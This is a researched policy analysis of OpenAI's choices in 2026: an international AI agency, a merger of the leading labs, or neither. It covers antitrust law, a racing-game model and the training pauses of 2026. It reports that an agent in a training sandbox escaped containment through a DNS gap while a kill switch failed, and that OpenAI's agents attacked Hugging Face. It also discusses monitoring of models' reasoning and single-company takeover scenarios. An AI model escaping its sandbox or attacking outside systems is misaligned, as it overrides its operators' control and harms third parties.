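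Britain is the most active of the governments that want common rules. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact". His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could become inspections, but Burnham has not proposed an agency to carry them out. France, which convened the Council meeting, was more emphatic. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and argued that the international community must now regulate it.

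Britain and France can draft an agreement and perhaps host an institution, but neither has authority over OpenAI's training in the United States. Without American support, an agency could do little more than test the models that labs chose to show it.

### Should OpenAI commit early anyway?

The best argument for an early commitment is that OpenAI can still affect the American position. Curi expects industry recommendations to heavily influence how Washington coordinates with China on AI risk. Trump's main objection is that international rules would hold back American companies. That would be harder to argue if the best-known of those companies offered to be inspected and explained which rules it could accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the Council for common testing standards and for work on verifying what models can do, so OpenAI would not be entirely alone.

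Verification also takes time to develop, and governments can't do all of that work without the labs. Researchers need real data centres where they can test monitoring devices, and people who will try to cheat those devices. OpenAI could offer both before any government agreed to a treaty. Diplomats would then have working verification methods if negotiations began after another serious incident. If negotiations never began, OpenAI would have lost some money and staff time but little ground to its competitors, which would meet the condition Altman set in October.

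The objection is that endorsing an agency commits OpenAI to nothing as long as no government will create one. The company gets credit for responsibility, keeps training, and can blame Washington or Beijing when nothing happens. It first called for an authority like the IAEA in 2023, and more than three years later none exists. OpenAI's defenders could fairly reply that a company cannot write treaties, but the first step in OpenAI's 2023 plan didn't need one. Companies would voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require. The 2024 testing agreement is a modest example, but OpenAI is not known to have given any outside body the power to stop its training.

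This objection is strong against a speech or an essay, but much weaker against a commitment with terms. OpenAI could promise to obey halt orders from an international body once Anthropic and Google had accepted the same rule, and open its unreleased models to foreign inspectors in the meantime. The promise would require nothing of OpenAI until the other two accepted, but the inspections would immediately reduce its secrecy and take up staff time. OpenAI could begin them before the US government favoured a treaty, although the government could still forbid them on security grounds.

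## What would it take to merge the leading labs?

A full merger of the leading labs would need clearance from competition authorities in several countries, approval from the OpenAI Foundation and a vote of Anthropic's shareholders. It almost certainly could not close by October 2027. The labs could instead set up a joint research institution, or one lab could agree to stop competing and help another. Either option would avoid some of these approvals, but US antitrust law would still apply.

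### Where do the three versions come from?

Hassabis's original proposal was less drastic than the "Demis plan" that Altman named after him. According to Sina, countries would have jointly run an institution where the best researchers worked on frontier AI. Hassabis modeled it on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954.

Hassabis now promotes a much more modest plan, an industry self-regulator similar to FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The labs would stay separate. Wallstreetcn's 龙 also describes Hassabis as DeepMind's former head, so he may no longer be able to commit Google to either idea.

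In its 2023 essay on superintelligence, OpenAI suggested a joint project that leading governments would set up and many existing research efforts would become part of. The essay covers the idea in one sentence, without specifying who would own the models, who would pay or what would happen to the companies.

CERN is only a partial guide to how such a project would work. Its members share the cost of accelerators that few could afford alone, and its budget is under $2 billion a year. OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion in a single funding round in October, according to Sina. CERN's founding convention also excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available. Governments would want frontier models for defence, and an institution worried about misuse could not publish them. AI companies would also be handing over the research their products depend on, whereas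 physicists did not have to close a profitable business to join CERN.

The remaining version, in which one lab stops competing and helps another, comes from OpenAI's own Charter.

### Does the Charter's promise to stop competing still stand?

Willison notes that OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details in individual agreements, but it said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

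Altman's April 2026 principles do not mention the Charter's promise to step aside for another project, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. But the principles did not repeal the Charter, and Altman wrote in them that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. OpenAI is not known to have announced a change to the promise.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and AI policy campaigners that monitors the company's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the terms on which the state did not oppose the restructuring, also commits OpenAI to keep publishing the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to pursue its mission. The promise therefore still stands, at least formally, though OpenAI has given little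 public indication of how it regards the obligation, according to Not For Private Gain.

The promise would be easy to avoid, because OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values and how close that project is to AGI. The promise also applies only if the other project is likely to build AGI first. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in a recent interview he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI thinks it is about to get there first, the clause does not oblige it to help anyone. To invoke the clause for Anthropic, the most obvious candidate, OpenAI would have to concede that its closest rival was both ahead and trustworthy. That would be very hard to reconcile with Altman's remark to staff that OpenAI could not give ground.

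### Why did the 2023 approach to Anthropic fail?

The only known attempt to combine two leading labs lasted a few days. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, the directors asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to replace him and discussed merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, according to Sina's account of a Reuters report. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research until late 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues after disagreements about how to build and govern AI safely.

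Amodei's full reasons are not public. Ilya Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. The board was also losing control of the company it wanted to merge, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him.

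The formal obstacles were lower then than they are now. Neither company had public shareholders, and a handful of nonprofit directors could act for OpenAI. The approach still failed because Amodei did not want the deal and OpenAI's staff opposed the board that proposed it. A future merger could face similar opposition, and researchers who object can resign. The buyer might then have the models and the computers but lack many of the people who know how to improve them.

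Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic have not obviously improved. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes an intense rivalry that may have sped up the boom in generative AI. According to Sina, the two were competing for investors in October and arguing over how Anthropic counts revenue from sales through cloud companies.

### Would US antitrust law allow it?

The main problem for a full merger is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. For labs that stay independent but coordinate, the main problem is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade.

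Under section 1, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because a company cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

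The US government has also treated a joint slowdown as a conspiracy before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. AI labs would be more sympathetic defendants, because the carmakers were delaying a safety improvement. But the government objected that competitors had agreed not to compete on innovation, and a joint limit on training would also restrict that competition.

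Labs can probably share safety research, warn each other about incidents and agree on how to test models. An agreement to delay releases or cap training would carry much more legal risk. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused four companies of making such an agreement, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit claims the alleged slowdown could harm paying subscribers. It has not proved that any agreement existed, but it means the labs have to worry about not only the government but also private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses.

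The Charter's promise has a similar problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop training frontier models. But if it agreed with Anthropic to stop competing, as the Charter envisages, a court could well treat that as an illegal agreement between competitors.

A full merger would remove the section 1 problem, since a company cannot conspire with itself, and the merged lab could slow down as much as it liked. But the merger itself would first have to be legal under section 7. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. Merging two firms with 20% of the market each would raise it by 800, because 40² is 1,600 and 20² + 20² is 800. The real shares depend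 on how the agencies define the market, but a merger of the leading labs would very probably exceed both limits.

The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that a merger that substantially lessens competition is illegal even if it benefits society in other ways. Federal antitrust agencies could choose not to challenge a merger of the leading labs, but state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

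The companies would also have to notify both agencies and wait at least 30 days. If the agencies asked for more documents, as they surely would, the review could easily take a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep competing during that time, because the law penalizes companies that start to coordinate before a merger is cleared. If OpenAI signed a deal in October 2027, a one-year review would end about seven months after the company's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

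Antitrust law treats a joint institution somewhat better. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge research joint ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in advance owes successful plaintiffs only their actual losses. But the Act generally does not protect members' promises to give up other research, unless the venture needs those promises to protect its secrets. A merger of research efforts would need such a promise, because labs that kept their own frontier programmes could go on racing.

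### Could the labs get an exemption?

Congress could change any of these rules. By early September, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, which cites Bloomberg. The same month, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to give the industry legal protection.

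FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also dismissed the request as a ruse.

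The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts from across the political spectrum for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most of them also rejected an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

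A business review letter would offer limited protection, because it does not stop private plaintiffs like those in the September lawsuit from suing. The Defense Production Act offers more. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for Covid. A future White House might use it for joint AI research, but the current one seems unlikely to after the "moat-digging" remark.

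All these requests and proposals concern coordination between separate companies. An exemption that let the companies merge would go much further, and there is no sign that any lab has asked for one.

### How would other countries respond?

The European Commission reviews mergers between companies with enough sales in the EU, wherever they are based, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly qualify. An in-depth review takes about six months after formal notification, and preliminary talks usually add several more. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also block mergers between foreign companies, as it did in 2023 with Microsoft's first proposal to buy Activision Blizzard, another American company.

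The merger might also need China's approval. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so a merger of the two might not meet the usual sales thresholds, but Chinese regulators can also review deals that fall below them. If Google joined, its parent company's sales to Chinese advertisers would make a review more likely. In 2018, Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of another chipmaker, NXP, after failing to get China's approval. Beijing has already objected to exclusive technology blocs, and it would have little reason to quickly approve a merger that created a dominant American lab.

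### Who at OpenAI would have to agree?

The Foundation could stop a merger on its own. The California memorandum requires its written approval for any sale of the company's material assets and any "Deemed Liquidation Event". Other documents define that term, but in investment contracts it usually includes a merger that leaves the existing owners with less than half of the votes.

The Foundation's approval would not be very independent of the company's. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the first year after the restructuring, although they owe different duties in each role. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September.

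OpenAI's mission would not prevent a merger. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

It is less clear how much weight the company's directors could give to shareholders. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. If a merger counted as a safety decision, they could accept a worse price to end the race. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security". Investors who lost money on the deal would probably argue in court for a narrow interpretation. Delaware law also normally requires a vote by the shareholders entitled to one, and partners such as Microsoft may have their own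 contractual rights.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the deal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

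The California memorandum gives the attorney general no explicit veto, and 21 days is much shorter than an antitrust review. The bigger risk is a lawsuit from the attorney general, who supervises charities and could argue that the Foundation was giving up control for too little. The Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

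### Who would control the merged company?

Anthropic's shareholders would also have to vote on a merger, and the company has been subject to rules on disclosing merger talks since it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. If OpenAI absorbed Anthropic, Delaware law would require approval from a majority of Anthropic's voting shares. If Anthropic instead bought OpenAI with new shares, the main American stock exchanges would require a vote because the purchase would increase the number of Anthropic shares by more than 20%. The base offering covered only about 5% of the company, so founders, employees and early investors probably still hold most of the shares and could decide the vote.

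Anthropic's shareholders would want most of the merged company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and OpenAI's target valuation is $1.25 trillion. At those values, the merged company would be worth about $3 trillion, and OpenAI's shareholders would receive about 42% of it.

Both figures have changed. Sina reported in October that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, fell below that price within a week, and by 4 December were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. If the number of shares has not changed, Anthropic is now worth about $2.17 trillion.

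| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's value | OpenAI holders' share at $1.25 trillion | OpenAI holders' share at $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $1.50 trillion | 45% | 48% |
| First-day close | $1.75 trillion | 42% | 44% |
| 4 December 2026 | $2.17 trillion | 37% | 39% |

OpenAI's shareholders would have a minority stake in every case, and a few weeks of trading changes that stake by about nine percentage points. The table assumes that neither company pays the other a premium. It also compares a market price with valuations that OpenAI hopes investors will accept, so the real stake could be lower.

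The Foundation's position would be weaker still. It held about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025, and new investment has probably reduced that stake. Even at 26%, it would own only about a tenth of the merged company, not counting its rights to further shares.

The Foundation does not need a large stake to control OpenAI, because it holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint the directors. But Anthropic's holders would have little reason to let a charity with a tenth of the shares choose the whole board. Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to eventually choose a majority of its own directors. The two companies would have to decide whether the Foundation or the Trust kept its powers, or design a new body. That may well be harder than agreeing on a price, because both bodies exist to prevent investors from taking control of a lab's mission.

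### Would a merger make AI safer?

A merger would remove the main reason each lab gives for not slowing down, which is competition from the others. If no serious rival were left, the merged lab could pause after a dangerous incident without losing customers or researchers, and Altman's condition that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors would no longer be an obstacle. The merged lab could also put all the labs' safety researchers to work on the same models.

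This argument depends on every major lab joining. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would leave Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs in the race. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, which would have to separate it from its other businesses or put it into a joint institution. The merged lab might still have a big enough lead to slow down safely, but its owners would have paid for a company worth $3 trillion or more and would expect it to use that lead. A single American lab far ahead of everyone else could also end up on the path Altman called terrible.

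Concentrated power is the more basic problem, and OpenAI has itself warned against it. In April Altman wrote that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". A merger could still be compatible with that pledge if the public had wide access to the merged lab's models. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* noted that Altman had not offered competition between providers as the alternative to concentrated power. A merger is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's latest essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

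Defenders of a merger can answer that one lab would be easier for governments to supervise than five. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and no lab could refuse a safety measure by arguing that its rivals had not adopted it. Member governments could also share control of a joint institution, so that no company or country decided alone when to release a model.

But separate companies also check one another, and a merger would remove much of that. Not For Private Gain reports that in July, OpenAI did not realize its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Researchers who lose confidence in one lab can currently move to another or start their own, as Amodei did. With a single lab, they could only stay or leave the field, and regulators would have no other developer to ask whether a safety claim was plausible. If that lab chose a flawed method for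 controlling its models, no other frontier lab would be trying a different one.

A joint institution under several governments, with outside inspectors, would address many of these concerns. But it would need almost everything an international agency would need, including American and probably Chinese consent, and would also require persuading the labs to give up their separate research.

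## What would it mean to back neither?

If OpenAI backs neither an agency nor a merger, it could try to win outright or keep competing without committing to anything. Altman has called trying to win outright terrible. OpenAI is already competing without a commitment, and that is the most likely result if the year ends without a decision.

### How would one company shut out the rest?

Altman's "Eliezer plan" works only if the first lab to reach recursive self-improvement uses its new wealth to starve rivals of chips, but the accounts don't explain how it would do this. The obvious way is to book the leading chipmakers' output years ahead and outbid everyone for memory, electricity and data centres. US antitrust law might not prevent this. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court ruled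 that such bidding is illegal only if the buyer sells its own products at a loss as a result and is likely to recover the loss later. A lab that could profit from every chip it bought would probably be safe, although exclusive contracts with chipmakers would be riskier.

Buying chips would also work slowly, because it would deprive rivals of next year's chips but leave them the ones already in their data centres. China is building its own chip industry, which an American company could not simply buy out. The US government could also intervene, since the Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce materials to other companies.

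Amodei wrote in November that the American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The single-company path therefore works only if recursive self-improvement is fast enough to make a lead of months permanent. If several labs achieve recursive self-improvement at about the same time, none can shut out the others.

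OpenAI is working towards the first step anyway because, as Sina points out, all the labs are racing for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI could therefore become able to shut out its rivals without deciding to try.

### What did Yudkowsky propose?

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the idea is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the big developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software stopped improving worldwide. He argued that a developer that built only weak, safe systems would not help, because someone else would build a dangerous one a few months later.

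He concluded that the first developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was using nanomachines to "burn all GPUs". He said he would tell anyone who objected, "I don't actually advocate doing that". He called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power a developer would need to stop others from destroying the world in the next six months or three years.

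Yudkowsky was mainly explaining why the problem is so hard. An AI strong enough to stop every other project would itself be dangerous, and its developers would have to make it safe on the first try. He thought no weaker, inherently safe system could stop the other projects.

Altman's version keeps the image but, as Sina notes, replaces the nanomachines with money, which would probably be too slow for Yudkowsky's purposes. Rivals could keep training on their existing chips for much of that six-month to three-year period.

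Yudkowsky now campaigns against anyone building superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to halt its development and monitor advanced chips. They have not softened their position since. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) offered free copies and told supporters "we need all hands on deck". *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) also called for immediate action.

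The treaty Yudkowsky wants is closest to the agency among Altman's three paths, because it would also need inspectors and a way to track chips. But Altman's agency would let labs continue under safety standards, while Yudkowsky wants them to stop. He wants governments to prevent companies from racing to recursive self-improvement, so "Eliezer plan" is a misleading name for such a race.

### Was the name aimed at Anthropic?

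According to 龙, some employees took Altman's description of advanced AI under one company's control as veiled criticism of Anthropic, a rival, because Yudkowsky has ties to its core members. The summary above 龙's article says Altman was hinting at a connection, but the article itself reports only how some staff understood him. Neither 龙 nor Sina reports a reply from Anthropic or Yudkowsky.

The interpretation is plausible because Altman made a similar remark on a podcast in August. He said some people are so nervous about AI's risks that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) described this as almost certainly a reference to Amodei.

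In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company sets an example that competitors then follow. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI" before others can build the unsafe kind. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

A milder version of the single-company path has defenders. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to leave room for what he calls "plan C". In Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over careless ones. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless ones catch up.

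Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as openly racing for dominance. In both cases a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore accelerate, and its opponents can reason the same way. In practice, the pause can also last only as long as the lead, which may be a few months. Releasing a safe system doesn't stop anyone else from building an unsafe one, unless the safe system can defend against it.

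### What is the case for committing to nothing?

A leading lab can influence rules and industry practice without endorsing any institution. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI could use its position in the same way. Governments are also more likely to consult a company whose models they use.

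Safety research also needs money, chips and access to the strongest models. Huxiu argues, about competition generally, that a lab that delays a model for too long loses users and developers, investors notice, and the lab then has less to spend on safety. Brockman told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that OpenAI's structure has to support "the commercial development that needs to happen" as well as the distribution of benefits. A lab that fell a year behind would also test its safety methods on models much weaker than the ones people worry about.

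Waiting also has some value. The US government opposes an agency, and a merger could take years to win approval, so OpenAI might commit to something that never happens. If it waits, it could still join whatever governments eventually create.

The argument is weak because a lab doesn't have to spend its revenue on safety. OpenAI was growing quickly when its superalignment team reportedly failed to get the computing power it had been promised. The argument also works equally well for every lab. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moves quickly but only 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. Altman could make the same calculation in OpenAI's favor, and both companies would keep racing even though at least one of them would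 be wrong.

### Why would neither lab slow down first?

A simple example with two labs shows the problem. Each lab can hold back or race. If AI development goes well, the labs share a prize of 100, which stands for profit and influence. If it ends in catastrophe, they get nothing. The labs split the prize equally if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20.

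Racing also makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% if both labs hold back, 70% if one races and 60% if both race. Each lab's expected payoff is its share multiplied by that chance. If both hold back, for example, each gets 50 × 0.9 = 45.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 14, B gets 56 |
| Lab A races | A gets 56, B gets 14 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

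Each lab gets 45 if both hold back and 30 if both race, so both would rather hold back together. But lab A does better by racing, whatever lab B does. It gets 56 instead of 45 if B holds back, and 30 instead of 14 if B races. Lab B faces the same choice, so both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Altman's position that he wants coordination but can't hold back while he waits for it.

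The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how dangerous racing is. If one lab racing alone cut the chance of a good outcome below about 56%, its expected payoff would fall below 45, and it would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. On Yudkowsky's view the chance is close to zero, so the racer should expect almost nothing. Much of his disagreement with the labs is about this chance, which they think is higher, at least for their own models.

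### What would verification or a law change?

Verification would let each lab promise to hold back for as long as the other does. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year. A lab that secretly races earns 56 a year until its rival notices and starts racing too, and 30 a year after that. If the rival notices after six months, the cheat ends up with 43, less than the 45 it would have had by keeping its promise. If the rival takes eight months, the cheat gets about 47. The break-even point is roughly seven months.

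In practice, inspectors would need to be much faster than that. With recursive self-improvement, a few weeks' head start could be worth more than all the months that follow. Verification also doesn't solve the problem of who goes first. If each lab expects the other to race, both will, since 30 is still better than 14.

A law with penalties could solve that problem. Suppose a lab that races has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose 40, an expected penalty of 20. If its rival holds back, racing is now worth 36 instead of 56, less than the 45 it would get by holding back too. If its rival races, racing is worth 10 instead of 30, less than the 14 it would get by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases, so neither lab has to trust the other. But the law still depends on inspection. If the chance of being caught fell to 25%, the expected penalty would be only 10, and racing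 against a rival that holds back would be worth 46, more than the 45 from holding back.

For now, labs can only slow down voluntarily, though Amodei has proposed a federal law that would include speed limits. A common objection to passing an American law is that it would not bind Chinese labs. In September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

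### Did the pauses of 2026 show that a lab can slow down alone?

If the example were the whole story, no lab would slow down first. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, though not by much.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But a kill switch failed, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

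The pause did set OpenAI back in some ways. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, Condon reports. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. The pause may also have eased a shortage of computing power. Earlier that month, OpenAI had so little to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

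OpenAI was also repairing a fault. A company whose agents keep escaping has good reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals are doing, because the next escape could bring lawsuits or new regulation. Stopping for those reasons is different from holding back to make the race safer.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and Amodei said the wait could increase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

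Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A third, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company, who might be able to settle the question, but they haven't publicly confirmed how much it gave up.

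Even if the delay is entirely real, the loss depends on how long it lasts. In the example, a lab that holds back alone while its rival races loses 16 points over a year, less than 2 over six weeks, and about half a point over 11 days. Concern about safety, or about its reputation with staff and regulators, could easily outweigh a loss that small. But six weeks is still a long time in a close race, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

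Anthropic's 14-day wait follows the same pattern. Amodei had previously called for 60 days (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If a lab built four frontier models a year, 14-day waits would total 56 days and 60-day waits would total 240. Anthropic accepted the shorter wait on its own, but a lab would find it much harder to accept the longer one unless its rivals did too.

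OpenAI did not publicly match Anthropic's delay. Hours after Amodei announced it, Altman and Brockman published their call for shared limits on superintelligence, and Altman pointed to OpenAI's September pause. RogerDearnaley thought safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay would slow Anthropic. If so, the delay gave Anthropic's closest rival little advantage.

These steps show that a leading lab can slow down alone for a few weeks, especially when it has its own reasons to, but not that OpenAI could hold back for six months while Anthropic and Google kept going. If it held back that long, OpenAI would probably lose any lead it had.

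## Could shared limits, an industry body or national law stand in for the choice?

A national law could do much of an international agency's work, because a government can order a lab in its own country to stop. But Congress is unlikely to pass one over Trump's objections by October 2027. Shared limits and an industry body are further along but much weaker. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits does not yet include a number, and the industry body OpenAI is founding with Google and Anthropic has no known power to punish a member.

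### What did Altman and Brockman propose?

Altman and Brockman write in *People must remain in control of the future* that labs should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and can loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also write that a lab should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it crosses each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

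The first principle is stricter than most safety rules because it would apply even to AI that behaves as its makers intended. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that "Something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." The agency Altman described in October would presumably let a lab continue once its model met the safety standards, but under the November principle a model could meet them all and still be too capable.

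The monitoring test could be hard to pass. Labs now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing models to get worse as models improve. He has suggested that one possible milestone would be developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. If labs adopted that milestone, they would have to stop at the first limit until someone developed one.

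Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called the OpenAI essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principles, but they do not yet restrict any lab because they give no number for a lab to exceed.

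### What is perplexity?

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose a test passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The probability of the whole passage is their product, 0.04. The typical probability per token is the fourth root of 0.04, or about 0.447. Perplexity is one divided by that, about 2.24, so the model was as uncertain as if it had faced 2.24 equally likely choices for each token. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Here the loss is about 0.80, and a lower loss means better prediction.

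OpenAI's scores were private until 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The scores below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

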